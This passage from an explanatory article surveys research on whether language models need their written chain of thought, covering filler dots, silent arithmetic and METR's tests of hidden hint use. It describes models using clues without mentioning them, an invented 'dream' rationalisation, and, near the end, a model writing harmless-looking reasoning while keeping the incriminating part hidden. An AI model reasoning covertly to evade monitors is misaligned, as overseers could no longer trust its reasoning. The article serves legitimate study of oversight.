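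Despite the failure on four facts, a model can often complete four steps in one pass if the prompt supplies the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two and three lookups perfectly and four more than 75% of the time. The bottleneck for that model may be recalling each fact from its weights in time for the next step to use it. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), models taught two invented facts failed to combine them without writing, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

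This may help explain results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes the model as a big step up on such questions, including ones the author had just made up. The author hypothesizes that Astra runs its layers in a loop, which would give it several chances to look up facts in its early layers before it writes a token. If so, two models of similar depth could differ greatly in how much they need to write.

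In arithmetic, the limit of what models can answer without written reasoning can shift quickly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models sums with five to seven nested operations and multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately after either the question or a count from 1 to 100. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models.

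| Model | Nested sums, no count | Nested sums, with count | Multiplication, no count | Multiplication, with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

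Baherwani and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they couldn't control how each company serves its model. They also couldn't write the start of replies from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which may have affected which responses they counted. Still, without writing, GPT-5.2 got a third of the multiplications right and GPT-5.5 got nearly all of them right. The Opera House digit puzzle only requires multiplying 8 by 1973, so a model like GPT-5.5 might no longer need to write "15,784" to solve it.

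In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning by 2026. The test question was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. As models improve, they can settle more questions before writing, and Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning. A finding that one model needed its written steps may therefore not hold for its successor. But people give better models harder work, so the share of everyday requests that need written reasoning might not fall.

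### Rows of dots

The count in the last table is filler, like the dots that Lanham and colleagues tried. It can help a model even though it contains nothing about the question.

In an early demonstration, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a very small model to say whether a list of digit strings contains three that add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 25, 41 and 44 qualify, since 2 + 4 + 4 and 5 + 1 + 4 both make 10. The model got every question right when it had a row of dots before its answer, and failed without them. It can use each dot to add up one pair of strings, then check in the final pass whether a third string completes any pair.

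This works because the pairs don't depend on each other. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on reasoning whose later steps depended on earlier results, it didn't learn to use the dots. Dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. The pass at each dot starts at the bottom layer with only a dot as input, and it can use a result from an earlier pass only from the layer where that result was computed upward. A written "34" enters at the bottom layer, so every layer of the next pass can use it.

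*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves this difference for a simplified transformer whose attention picks out one token at a time. The task is to work out whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The number of written steps needs to grow only in proportion to the list's length, while the number of dots would have to grow faster than any fixed power of that length.

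Larger recent models can use filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, DeepSeek V3 was given small chains of equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?", which requires finding 102, 81 and 243 before reaching 164. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% with filler dots after the question, but filler before the question gave no gain on the tasks tested. Inside the model, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in order from lower to higher layers, as they did in a single pass without dots. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots probably gave the model more room for a chain it could already attempt in one pass, rather than extra steps.

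Copying the states that the model stored at the dots from one question to a second changed the second question's answer in 35% of cases, but produced the first question's answer in only 6%. The stored states clearly affect the answer, though most of the changes came from disrupting the computation.

Filler can help a model without giving it room to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues found that on one version of the multiplication task, Qwen3-235B still gained from filler when they blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. Something else, such as a shift in attention or position, must have caused that gain. Filler can also lower accuracy. When it consisted of words such as animal names, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to nearly zero, as the model dropped the short answer format and wrote long outputs.

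Evidence on which models benefit most is mixed. Greenblatt saw the largest gains in the most capable models, while *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that smaller models tended to gain more on MMLU and ARC. The tasks may explain the difference, since a strong model has little to gain on questions it can already answer.

Filler makes it harder to say whether a model needs its written reasoning. Suppose a model gives its answer with probability 0.40 without reasoning, 0.85 when a row of dots of the same length replaces the reasoning, and 0.90 with the reasoning itself. Deleting the reasoning lowers the probability by 0.50, of which 0.45 comes from losing the extra forward passes and only 0.05 from losing the words. Someone who deleted the reasoning would conclude that the model needs it, while someone who edited the words could find that the answer barely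 changed and conclude that the model doesn't need it. Both would be right about what they tested, because the model needs the tokens but hardly needs what they state.

A test of whether a model uses its written steps should therefore compare the reasoning with filler of the same length, as well as with no reasoning. Filler is still an imperfect substitute, because a model writing real sentences also has to choose each word, which may leave less capacity for other work than writing a row of dots does. The strongest evidence that the words matter is an edit to them that changes the answer to one predicted in advance, as in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup puzzles, because extra room for computation can't explain why the model follows a changed name.

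### Hints that take work to use

If a model must write down a calculation to use a hint, the calculation should show up in its reasoning. Most hint tests use hints that need no calculation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether more demanding hints are harder to use without writing out the reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics questions along with a hint to the answer. It kept only questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without a hint, and the answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the hint.

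METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a note in some code giving the answer as 4002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. Another was an email that set a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and said to add 4 to the solution. For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing. METR called a clue trivial if the model almost always could, and classed it as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. A Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and a leaked grading function were all trivial for every model. Zaman and Srivastava used the first two kinds, so their models did not need to mention the hint to use it.

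METR used a relaxed standard that counted a response as faithful if it either showed every major step of working out the clue or mentioned using a clue. Among 21,272 responses where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. Under the stricter standard, which required mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

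One of METR's invented examples shows how much the two standards differ. The clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the relaxed test because the text contains the full calculation the model used, even though the dream is a made-up account of where the steps came from.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the question, reasoning and output without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. The detection rate averaged 99% even for clues that models could use without any writing. So a detector can tell that a model used a clue even when the reasoning never mentions it, perhaps because an answer that appears without a derivation is suspicious. The false alarms would matter more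 in ordinary use, because if one response in a hundred relied on a clue, about four out of five of the detector's flags would be wrong.

Without special prompting, the models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. This is less of a problem for the result on difficult clues, because a model that can't work out a clue silently has to do some of the work in its text, regardless of the prompt.

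### Some of the text, but not all of it

In the example of the ten rounds, one pass can do up to six rounds, so the model needs to write only one intermediate number. The result of the fourth, fifth or sixth round (22, 11 or 34) would do. If the model writes all ten numbers, deleting the 11 need not change the answer, because either the 22 or the 34 is enough to reach it. The model needs some written text to get the answer, but most of the sentences it writes may be unnecessary.

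The text also doesn't have to include everything that affected the answer. A model that writes only "34" has done six rounds that readers can't see. Other influences, such as a user's stated opinion, can act in the same passes without lengthening the chain. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning for a hard task and keep the incriminating part in its activations. They also note that some dangerous actions may not require difficult reasoning.

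Even when a model must write to reach its answer, people might not be able to understand the text. A model could in principle give words its own meanings, and Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits it learns from human writing to make that unlikely. Sheffield and colleagues' measure doesn't detect such a change, because it counts tokens as readable based on how developers built and trained the model, even if later training has made the reasoning hard to follow.

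A single response can also answer two questions. Suppose a doctor asks a model which drug to prescribe and at what dose. The model may need a page of arithmetic on the patient's weight and kidney function to work out the dose. But it may have favoured the drug from the first line because the prompt mentioned a brand name, in which case any reasons the page gave for the drug would be rationalisation. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the brand name's influence.
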